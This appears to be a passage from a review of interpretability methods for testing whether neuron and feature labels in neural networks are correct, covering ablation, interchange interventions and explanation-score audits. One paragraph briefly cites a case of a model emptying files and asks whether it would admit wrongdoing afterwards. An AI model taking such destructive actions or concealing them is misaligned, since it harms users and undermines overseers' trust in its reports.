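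To test the second criterion, a researcher removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers decode the information, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain, while leaving the outputs of probes for other properties almost unchanged.

Removing the information must also make the output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, its answer may be worse, but the intervention has probably disturbed its information about tense.

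#### Why a unit has to be able to be wrong

The third criterion rules out labels that fit only by definition. Suppose the dog unit fires on a passage about a wolf, and the model then writes that the wolf needs a lead and a bowl of kibble. A natural explanation is that the model misclassified the wolf as a dog, but this works only if the unit stands for dogs even when it fires on a wolf. If a researcher widened the label to cover everything that makes the unit fire, no firing could count as a mistake, so the label couldn't help explain the model's error.

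Ordinary physical signs can't misrepresent. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses smoke as an example of something that carries information about fire, and notes that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. If representing something were just carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible.

Some of the dog unit's 995 unexplained firings might therefore be the network's errors rather than faults in the label. But a researcher could excuse any bad label this way, so Harding adds a test. In her example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT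 then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the result supports the explanation. In the wolf case, the researcher would lower the dog unit's activation and see whether the kibble disappeared.

A very reliable unit can still meet this criterion, because the error only has to be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's first two but rejects this criterion, arguing that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and so doesn't belong in a test for representation. This disagreement makes little difference to most experiments on labels, since few of them test for misrepresentation.

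Harding's second criterion is the harder one to satisfy. No one can check every plausible probe or every other property, so she treats her conditions as an ideal that experiments can approximate, for example by training several probes. If two properties are too closely correlated to separate, there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

### Ablation, steering and interchange

Researchers who test a single unit usually use simpler interventions. In ablation, they fix the unit at zero or at its average value and see what the model does worse. This can show that the model depends on the unit for a particular input. Steering can show how the unit can affect the output, but researchers often raise the activation far above its usual level, to values it may never reach in normal use.

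An interchange intervention replaces the unit's activation with the value it had on another input. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", which a model should complete with "2024". They run "The year after 2000 is" and record the unit's activation, then run the 2023 prompt with the recorded value in its place. If later layers get the year from this unit, the output should become "2001", although the prompt still says 2023. The model must already do the task perfectly, because otherwise a wrong answer might have nothing to do with the label.

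The predictions depend on what later layers use the unit for. The table gives them for the case where no other unit carries the same information, and includes a second interchange with "The year after 1987 is".

| What later layers get from the unit | Set to zero | Value from 2000 | Value from 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole year | Worse at 2024 | 2001 | 1988 |
| The last two digits | Worse at 2024 | 2001 | 2088 |
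| That some year is present | Worse at 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |
| Nothing | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 |

Ablation doesn't distinguish the first three rows. The interchange with 2000 distinguishes the third from the first two, and the interchange with 1987 distinguishes the first from the second. An output of "2001" is therefore strong evidence that the unit affects which year the model writes, but a researcher needs more pairs of prompts to find out exactly what information the unit carries.

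This is a demanding test for one neuron, because a single number would have to encode which year appears. When Huang and colleagues tested labels for GPT-2 XL's neurons with interventions, they found little evidence of the expected causal influence. But even if a neuron fails to change 2024 into 2001, later layers could still use it to detect that a year is present. To test for that role, one prompt should contain a year and the other should not.

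A researcher could test the dog unit similarly, by running "The kitten heard the doorbell and began to" while setting the unit to the value it has in the same sentence about a spaniel. If later layers use the unit as a sign of dogs, "bark" should become more likely. This is a form of steering, but it keeps the activation at a level that the model produces on real text.

### Selective units and important units

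Evidence that labels and use can come apart dates from before the recent work on language models. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one class of image are also the ones a network needs most. They calculated each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

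where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on dog pictures and 1 on everything else scores 3/5, or 0.6. They then set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss increased.

In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. In a larger ImageNet classifier, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through highly selective units might be misleading.

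Bolei Zhou and colleagues agreed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that removing one unit barely changes a network's overall accuracy, but they found that it tends to significantly reduce accuracy on a few classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, for example, the network became much worse at recognising classes related to beds. Such damage can be hard to see in an overall average. If accuracy falls by 30 percentage points on 4 classes out of 365, overall accuracy falls by only about a third of a point.

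Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied these narrower effects in a classifier for 365 kinds of scene in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They used an updated version of Network Dissection to label the 512 units in the classifier's last convolutional layer, and removed units one at a time to find those that mattered most for each kind of scene. For ski resorts, the four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed several units at once and tested how well the network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, a task on which guessing would be right 50% of the time.

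| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% |
| 20 most important | 53.5% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units for ski resorts hardly affected accuracy over all 365 scenes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers removed the 20 most important units for each kind of scene in turn, accuracy on that scene fell to an average of 53.0%.

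These results are good evidence that the units the network relied on had sensible labels. They are weaker evidence that a unit with a sensible label will be important, because Bau and colleagues chose units by how much damage removing them caused, not by their labels. The units that best matched a concept also tended to be important for many classes. This may explain part of the conflict with Morcos and colleagues, who measured selectivity for whole classes and cautioned that their results might not apply to features. A snow unit might help a network recognise glaciers and igloos as well as ski resorts, so it could be important and have a clear label but a low class selectivity score.

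#### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues ran a more direct test on a network that generates pictures of churches, this time choosing units by their labels. The units in such a network are active before the picture exists, so a "tree" unit is one whose activity matches the places where trees later appear. When the researchers removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been hiding them.

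They also forced 20 "door" units to be active at chosen places in a picture. This could add a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, and the door's size and style suited its surroundings. But the same activations almost never produced a door in the sky or on a tree. The label correctly described an effect the units could have, but other parts of the network determined whether that effect occurred.

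The label "window" was less complete. In a network that generates kitchens, one unit's peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture had a large window, but the network often drew large windows without activating that unit. An earlier paper from the same group, *GAN Dissection* (2018), found that removing 20 units could erase most people, curtains or windows from pictures of conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller. The researchers suggest that a conference room has to have chairs, so the network has learned no alternative to drawing them.

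#### What ablation can't show about selectivity

Matthew Leavitt and Morcos later argued that both sides had relied too heavily on removing single units. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), they note that several units may do the same job, so removing one can be misleading. Ablation also tests a network already trained with the unit in place, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. They therefore trained new networks with a penalty on selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes the results as casting doubt on whether class selectivity is functionally important, though it also reports that removing many units at once had suggested a mild benefit from selectivity.

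For labels, though, it matters less whether a network could have worked without selective units. Someone who wants to know whether this network uses its snow unit as a sign of snow can get evidence from the unit it actually learned.

### Labels written from a unit's effects

If a label should reflect how the model uses a unit, researchers could base it on how the unit affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues tried this on about 12,000 sparse features and neurons from four language models in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). One of their methods multiplies a unit's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every possible next token. GPT-4o mini then writes a label based on the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens. Another sets the unit to a high value on 32 random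 passages and bases the label on the tokens whose scores change most.

One feature fired mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it made the model more likely to write about war. Neither observation fully describes the feature, but together they suggest that it promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

The researchers tested labels in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit according to its label and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first group. For the output test, the researchers generated text while steering the unit and while steering each of two random units. Another language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

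Labels based on top-activating examples did better on the input test, and labels based on effects generally did better on the output test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. The input test is lenient because a label passes however small the difference in activation, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. Still, if the two kinds of label describe the same thing, it is hard to explain why each consistently did better on a different test.

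They also compared pairs of labels by hand for 100 sparse features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the labels described complementary aspects, and for another 23, the label based on effects was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. One of these features fired on mentions of notable places, organisations and events, while the tokens it promoted suggested self-reflection and purpose.

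Labels based on effects can also lead researchers to inputs that their samples missed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that had never fired on the available text and wrote prompts for them using tokens and labels from the two methods. They activated 62% of the features from one part of the model and 9.1% from another. But for 73% of the activated features, a successful prompt was just a start-of-text marker and a single token, while sentences written by a language model worked for only 12%. Many of these features may therefore fire rarely or never on ordinary text.

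However, steering a unit may only make the model produce a particular word. For example, a unit might fire on "hot" in restaurant reviews and make "dog" more likely. Its promoted tokens might suggest the label "dogs", and amplifying it would fill the output with "dog", so the label could pass the output test even though the unit has nothing to do with dogs. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel is a real case, since its effect is easier to describe as a word than as a concept. Reading tokens directly from a unit's direction has a further limit, because some features, such as those that track a word's position, may not correspond to any words.

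### What a feature's weights can reveal

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, analysed features from their weights alone, without running any text through the model. They compared each feature's weights with the model's own to estimate which input tokens would activate the feature and which output tokens it would promote. They also estimated how it would affect attention, which determines how much information each token takes from earlier ones.

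The researchers classed a feature as semantic if its ten most closely associated tokens were similar in spelling and meaning and its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of features in two Gemma 2 models met both criteria when judged by their output tokens. The exact share depends on the thresholds, which the researchers set using one layer of each model, but changing the thresholds had little effect on the pattern across layers.

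In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early features had a coherent set of output tokens, while over half of those in the last layer did. Many early features clearly responded to particular input tokens, but hardly any features after the first third of the model did. A researcher who labelled features only by the words they promote would therefore miss most of what the early features do.

Liu and Deng then checked their predictions by ablation. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its predicted token more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size. This was partly to be expected, because they had picked features whose weights add directly to those scores. Later layers could still have cancelled the effect, but they generally didn't.

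The results for attention challenge ordinary labels more. Some features mainly influenced which tokens a given token attended to, and others made later tokens more likely to attend to it. When the researchers removed features of the first kind, the median effect on the predicted attention was 43 to 2,161 times as large as for comparison features. For the second kind, it was 9 to 37 times as large. Suppose a feature fires on "spaniel" and makes the later word "his" take information from that token. The label "dogs" might correctly describe when the feature fires, but the feature would be helping the model work out who "his" refers to.

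### Deleting single-word features

The simplest features should be the easiest to test for use. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They deleted each feature's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the model's score for that word. In 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of a model, deleting these features lowered the score significantly more than deleting other features of similar strength.

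Many of the individual effects were small. About half of the features were for ordinary nouns, and deleting one of these lowered the word's score by an average of 0.063, which would reduce the word's odds by about 6% if nothing else changed. Only 13% of these features changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers. "Causally necessary" is therefore a strong term for a result that is mostly a difference between groups of features.

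The test also covers only one way a model might use a concept. If a feature fires on the word "dog", Cho and colleagues measure how deleting it affects the model's score for "dog" as the next word. But "dog" rarely follows "dog" in a text, so the information is more likely to matter later, such as when the model chooses "barked" over "meowed". They also found that deleting features in late layers had a larger direct effect on the word's score, while deleting them in early layers caused more disruption in the layers that followed.

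The results also varied between dictionaries. With the LlamaScope autoencoders, the word's rank among possible outputs, estimated from the same layer, stayed within twice its original value for 96% to 98% of features, so the remaining activations usually still pointed to the word. With the GemmaScope autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, the figure was 62% to 71%.

Cho and colleagues conclude that researchers should repeat causal tests whenever they change dictionaries. Their comparison of GemmaScope with LlamaScope doesn't establish this by itself, because the main tests used the two on different models. But they also matched 627 words across two kinds of dictionary trained on the same Gemma models, and features from one kind had clearly stronger effects on later layers. A unit's causal importance, like its label, can therefore depend partly on how a researcher has divided up the network's activations.

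### From causal relevance to causal role

Hu and colleagues place these problems in a broader account of how to infer mechanisms. They warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then propose five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that later computation uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
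4. Distinguish the roles of individual parts from the way those parts are organised.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs, and use it to reconsider the choice of unit.

The third principle matters most for labels. A unit is causally relevant if changing it changes the network's behaviour. Its causal role is the particular job it does, and many different jobs could produce the same effect. Removing a snow unit makes a network worse at recognising ski resorts, but so might removing a unit that detects large white areas or bright light.

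Research on songbirds shows that the effect of an intervention can be misleading. Suddenly silencing a brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song at once, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the song is disrupted only for a while and then recovers. According to Hu and colleagues, the sudden silencing disturbed other circuits that receive signals from the region, so it didn't isolate what the region itself does.

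Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is. When researchers remove some of the components that control attention in a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Redundancy has a similar effect even without compensation. Suppose three dog units each add 1 to a total, and a later layer treats the passage as being about dogs if the total is at least 1. Removing any one unit leaves that result unchanged, so a researcher who tested them separately would conclude that the network uses none of them. Removing all three at once would show that the network does use them.

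Neuroscientists have used this approach on mice that were waiting to make a movement. When they briefly silenced a planning area on one side of the brain, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover by the end of the waiting period. The two sides could apparently restore each other, which no experiment on only one side would have revealed.

Hu and colleagues recommend identifying a part's role by stating what it is supposed to do and working out what else should change if that is right. If the dog unit acts as a sign of dogs, raising its activation in a passage about an unnamed pet should make "bark", "kennel" and "lead" more likely. If it only promotes the word "dog", those words should change much less. If it helps the model connect a pronoun to an animal, the main change should be in attention. Under all three accounts, removing the unit could make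 the model write "dog" less often.

### Labels for units that do little

A label can be right about what excites a unit even if the unit hardly affects the output. Liu and Deng note of their own method that deleting a feature tests what it contributes to later computation, not what it recognises. A researcher could still use the unit with no outgoing weights as an excellent dog detector, even though it would be useless to the network.

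A label needs evidence of use when it is meant to explain the model's behaviour or show how the model represents something. Anthropic, for instance, took the firing of a "guilt and shame" feature as evidence that its model represented emptying some files as morally wrong. To help test this, researchers could set the feature to its value from a harmless file-editing task and see whether the model became more willing to empty the files, or less likely to admit afterwards that it had done something wrong. If the only change was that the model used the word "sorry" less often, the feature might have more to do with the language of apology than with a judgement about the act.

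## Whether a high explanation score shows that a label is right

To test whether a network uses a concept, a researcher needs a task that depends on that concept. Nobody has designed such a task for every unit, so the evidence for most labels is an explanation score. OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that, by GPT-4's estimate, the label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest firing. Later studies have tested how reliable such scores are by checking the labels on other inputs, checking the scores themselves, and scoring labels that should score badly.

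### The 2023 audit of GPT-2's best labels

Huang and colleagues audited OpenAI's labels in the year they came out. They counted about 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with scores of at least 0.8, roughly the top 0.6%, and picked 300 at random. If high scores indicated good labels, the labels for these neurons should have been among the method's best.

For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fell under the label and wrote a sentence containing each one. It also judged whether corpus text that made the neuron fire fell under the label. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. One neuron labelled "color-related words" fired in a sentence about a violet and pink sky but did not fire on "magenta", and it also fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery.

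On average, the forward probability was 0.64 and the reverse probability was 0.50. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / (0.64 + 0.50), was 0.56. When the researchers paired labels with random neurons, F1 was zero. The labels therefore gave information about their neurons, but the neurons did not fire in more than a third of the cases the labels covered.

The figure of 0.50 depends on how many unexplained firings the corpus search adds, so it does not mean that half of a neuron's firings on ordinary text were unexplained. If a neuron fires on 13 of the 20 sentences written for its label and the search adds 13 unexplained firings, the reverse probability is 13/26, or 0.50. If a longer search had added 39 instead, it would be 13/52, or 0.25, for the same neuron and label. The forward probability also depends on the test, because GPT-3.5's 20 examples count equally however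 rare they are in real text.

The test was also strict because it counted any activation above zero as firing, so a label that described only a neuron's strong responses would do badly. Researchers who think weak firing matters little, as Bricken and colleagues do, could reasonably discount some of the errors.

Among the 300 neurons, F1 correlated with GPT-4's score at about −0.1, so a higher score did not indicate a better label within this group. But all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to hide any relationship. Huang and colleagues did not test low-scoring labels, so their result does not show whether a label that scores 0.9 is usually better than one that scores 0.2.

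#### What the errors looked like

Some labels needed only a small change to be more accurate. A neuron labelled "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after the word "on", and it did not fire on days that came after other words. A label that mentioned "on" would have avoided many errors of both kinds.

Huang and colleagues also read 100 labels with unexplained firings and found at least six neurons that fired on the opposite of the labelled concept. One neuron labelled as firing on small or minor changes responded about as strongly to "a major turning point" as to "a minor turning point". It may have responded to the size of a change, whether large or small. More often, the unexplained firings were unrelated to the label but shared a coherent concept, as we would expect from a polysemantic neuron.

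Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had a forward probability of 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the rest. They are also easier to check. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear what would refute a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", because it might cover all Italian food or only pizza toppings. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on how the tester reads the label.

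#### Changing the labelled neurons

In the second half of the audit, Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions, which replace neurons' activations on one input with their activations on another. They picked concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together covered about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels, and wrote two tasks for each. One number task was to convert miles to kilometres, and one location task was to name a country's capital.

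The researchers then replaced the activations of a growing share of neurons, chosen by the score of their label for the concept, at random, or by how closely their measured activations followed the concept. Neurons chosen by label changed the answer as predicted about as often as random neurons did, except on tasks about numbers, where they did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measured correlation did far better than both. In the first layer, the 20% with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's behaviour in the expected way.

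This result counts against the labels more than against choosing neurons by what activates them, since the most effective neurons were also chosen by their activations. The comparison was slightly uneven, because the correlation method used activations on the test inputs themselves, while OpenAI's labels came from other text.

### How ten passages can hide an error

OpenAI's scoring method used five top passages and five random ones, so it had little chance of catching most of these errors. In the earlier example, a neuron fires only on "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". All five top passages contain "2000", so only a random passage with "2001" can expose the error. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the label can still get a perfect score 99.5% of the time. If all 300 neurons in the audit had an error this rare, the method would expose only one or two of the errors on average.

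A researcher would need about 3,000 random passages to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one with "2001", since 0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05. Writing sentences to fit the label is far more efficient, because about half of them will contain "2001". The same calculation applies to unexplained firings that are too weak to appear among the top five passages.

### Testing the scores themselves

The labelling method could be sound even if this way of scoring it is not. Oikarinen and colleagues examined 18 metrics, including most of those that researchers had used to judge labels, to see which ones could recognise a label that was too broad or too narrow. They scored four possible labels for their toy "pets" unit, which fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo:

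| Label | Forward probability | Reverse probability | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

IoU (intersection over union) is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. Of the three metrics, only IoU scores "pet" above all the other labels. Reverse probability scores "animal" just as high. Forward probability has the opposite bias and scores "dog" and "cat" as high as "pet". The bias in reverse probability matters because many studies have shown people a neuron's top-activating examples and asked whether a label fits them, which measures only the reverse probability among strong firings.

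Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two general tests. Each starts with a list that marks which inputs contain the correct concept. In the missing-labels test, they delete about half of the marks at random, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they mark other inputs at random until there are about twice as many marks, as if the label were too broad. A good metric should give both altered lists a lower score. A metric passed only if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of units in both tests. They used real units from vision and language models as well as simulated ones.

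Five metrics clearly passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall), IoU and F1. Most of the others failed because concepts are usually rare. The "2000" neuron shows why. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 passages contain "2000" and another 10 contain "2001". The correct label, "2000", gets a perfect score on every metric below. The label "2000 and 2001" gets these:

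| Metric | Score for "2000 and 2001" | Passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse probability | 1 | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | No |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | No |
| Correlation | 0.71 | Yes |
| F1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| IoU | 0.50 | Yes |

Accuracy is high because the label correctly predicts that the unit won't activate on 9,980 passages that contain neither year. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on passages that activate the unit and the accuracy on those that don't. Ten errors barely lower the accuracy on the passages that don't, because there are so many of them. The metrics that passed give no credit, or much less, for the passages that everyone agrees are irrelevant.

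The AUC that Bykov and colleagues used to choose labels failed the missing-labels test, so it can favour labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same bias in the difference between a unit's average activation on inputs that fit the label and its average on inputs that don't. They point out that such metrics can still suit tests on newly generated pictures. A researcher who compares generated pictures of dogs with ordinary photographs will usually assume that none of the photographs contain dogs. Some do, but these metrics are less sensitive to that mistake.

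#### Correlation on a biased sample

Correlation passed when the researchers calculated it from all the inputs, but failed when they used OpenAI's method, which mixes top and random examples. They used 25 of each, more than OpenAI did. On the extra-labels test, the score fell for only 60% of real units. In the example above, a sample of 25 random passages would include one with "2001" only about 2.5% of the time.

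They then tested the metrics on units whose correct labels they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They used each metric to score every unit with every candidate label, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. On this measure, 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation over all inputs got 0.88, the best of any metric, but correlation on top and random examples got only 0.66.

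These results are stronger evidence for choosing correlation than for using the two tests to judge which metrics work. F1 passed both tests and scored 0.81 at recognising known labels, but forward probability scored 0.80 despite failing one. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient, and that output neurons may differ from the hidden neurons researchers most want to label.

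Balanced samples are still common. The detection scores that Paulo and colleagues introduced use equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate a feature, so they estimate balanced accuracy, which failed the extra-labels test. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) judges each label on 20 passages, 10 of which activate the neuron. Its language model, designed to keep few neurons active at once, averaged 0.866 over 100 neurons. A dense model of the same width scored 0.667, and the smallest dense model scored 0.565, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

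The gap is good evidence that the sparse model's neurons are easier to label, because the same test was used for all the models. It is much weaker evidence that any particular label is right. If a label wrongly covers something that appears in 0.1% of the passages where the neuron doesn't fire, a sample of ten such passages will include it only about 1% of the time.

### Scoring labels that should fail

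A score is also hard to interpret without knowing what a bad label would get. Huang and colleagues used random pairings as a simple control for this. Training a probe on 16 neurons with similar labels raised F1 from 0.56 to 0.73, but a probe on 16 random neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement came from training a probe and using more neurons rather than from the labels.

#### Shuffled labels

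In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) used a stricter control on a model that operates a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and looked for features that were especially active when the robot was about to succeed or fail. A second model labelled a feature using clips in which the feature's activity rose sharply. A judge given only the label then predicted which new clips would activate the feature.

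Over 12 combinations of a feature and a task, the labels had an average AUROC of 0.76. (AUROC is another name for AUC, so guessing gets 0.5.) Labels shuffled between features averaged 0.58 on the same clips. That is above chance, perhaps because several labels describe similar movements. The correct labels beat the shuffled ones in 11 of the 12 cases, but the individual results varied widely:

| Feature | Label, shortened | Its score | Shuffled label's score |
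|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | Placing a book in a caddy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 748 | Lifting and carrying a book | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 35 | Empty arm swinging into the workspace | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 850 | Open gripper approaching a moka pot | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Feature 132's label had the highest score here, but another feature's label predicted its activity almost as well, so the score is poor evidence for anything specific about placing books. Beating the control is not enough either, since feature 35's label did so while predicting little better than chance. For feature 850, the control label predicted activity much better than the feature's own label.

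Rogers and colleagues had only about 24 clips per combination, so each score could easily be off by 0.2. The average advantage over shuffled labels was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.35 once they allowed for differences between features. They conclude that the method works on the whole but that each label is still a hypothesis. This is sensible, although the interval is wide enough to include zero, so the claim that the method works on the whole is also somewhat tentative.

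#### Networks with random weights

Another control keeps the labelling method but removes what the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing, which tests whether a label predicts the particular words that activate a feature.

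In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was larger in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in their one-layer model. However, the method did give low scores, close to chance, when Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice.

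A network with random weights can still pass on information about which word it received. One feature in such a network fired on the word "papers", and its label mentioned that word. Another fired on "small". Labels like these can predict activations very well and may correctly describe when the features fire, but a high score does not show that the network has learned the concept.

Only the trained models had features that fired on many different words and still had accurate labels. Features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, even in later layers. An average score doesn't show this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract the features are and routinely comparing trained networks with random ones.

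#### Random dictionaries

Labels can also score well when the autoencoder is partly random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on real language models but kept some parts at or near random values. In the version closest to normal training, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Its labels scored an average of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder.

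This is weaker evidence than it looks that the score can't tell real features from random ones, because the control leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder, which determines when each feature fires, trained freely, and the score tests only whether a label predicts firing. The directions could also move considerably. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a concept at right angles to that point.

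Freezing the encoder at random values is a more relevant control for labels. In that control, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the score distinguishes learned firing patterns from random ones. But a researcher who looked only at the best-scoring features from a random encoder could still collect thousands of plausible labels from a dictionary of 73,728 features.

The same problem affected a test that intervened on the model. Korznikov and colleagues replaced some of the feature activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", to see whether the model would place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French. The nearly random dictionary scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. The researchers trained a mask to choose which features to replace, so a good score shows only that some combination of features can produce the edit, not that a particular feature does what its label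 suggests. They present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders are useless.

### Asking people about the whole range of activations

All of these scores relied on language models or existing annotations to decide whether an input fitted a label. People can judge this too, but most studies have asked them only about top-activating examples. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used paid raters to estimate the correlation between a label and a neuron's activations across the whole ImageNet validation set.

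Asking three people about every picture would have cost about $600 for a single neuron and label. A small random sample would be cheap, but might contain no pictures of the labelled concept. The researchers therefore used importance sampling. An image-recognition model called SigLIP estimated which pictures fitted the label, and they showed raters more of the pictures likely to have a large effect on the correlation. They then gave those pictures less weight to correct for this, so a picture that was 50 times as likely to appear as in a random sample counted one fiftieth as much. The same weighting could correct scores based on top and random examples, provided the sample includes enough cases where the label fails.

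Raters' mistakes also matter more when a concept is rare. In a trial, raters were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose 50 of 50,000 pictures show a lizard. One rater who looked at them all would correctly mark about 44 but also mark about 6,500 without a lizard. To reduce the effect of such mistakes, the researchers combined ratings using Bayes' rule. If a picture has a 1% prior probability of showing a lizard and two raters say it does, the odds rise by a factor of (0.87/0.13)², or about 45, which brings the probability to only 31%.

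Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers and compared five ways of writing labels. The best, a version of Oikarinen and Weng's method limited to one concept per neuron, had an average correlation of only 0.19. CLIP-Dissect, another method that chooses labels using an image-and-text model, came second with 0.16. INVERT and two methods based on large language models, including MAIA, averaged about 0.12 each.

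A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in a neuron's activations. Rating errors cause some of the shortfall, and a yes-or-no label can't predict how strongly a neuron will fire even if it correctly predicts when. But these five methods had done best in an automated comparison, so the low figure is a serious problem for the view that short labels describe most of what these neurons respond to.

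The researchers suggest that the winning method did best because it was the only one designed to fit the whole range of activations, while the language-model methods concentrated on the highest ones. This is plausible, but the winning method also had an advantage because the model it used to choose labels, SigLIP, helped to select the pictures and, in half of the results, to set the prior probabilities. When every picture had the same prior, the method still came first in both classifiers, but by a smaller margin.

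### What a better metric can repair

These results allow a fairly strong defence of explanation scores, because researchers can stop using the metrics that failed, correct for biased samples and report the score a shuffled label would get. The dog unit from the first section, which fires on 450 of 500 dog passages and on 995 others, shows how much the choice of sample matters. Its top five examples would almost certainly be about dogs, and five random passages would usually contain nothing that makes it fire, so OpenAI's method would tend to give the label a score close to 1. If each activation is treated as on or off, the correlation over all 100,000 passages is 0.53 and F1 is 0.46.

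Those lower numbers are less misleading, but they don't show what kind of error the unit makes. A unit that missed many dogs and fired on nothing else could have the same F1 as the dog unit. Reporting the forward and reverse probabilities with the base rate would show that the dog unit rarely misses a dog but often fires without one, which is more useful than a single score to someone using the unit as an alarm.

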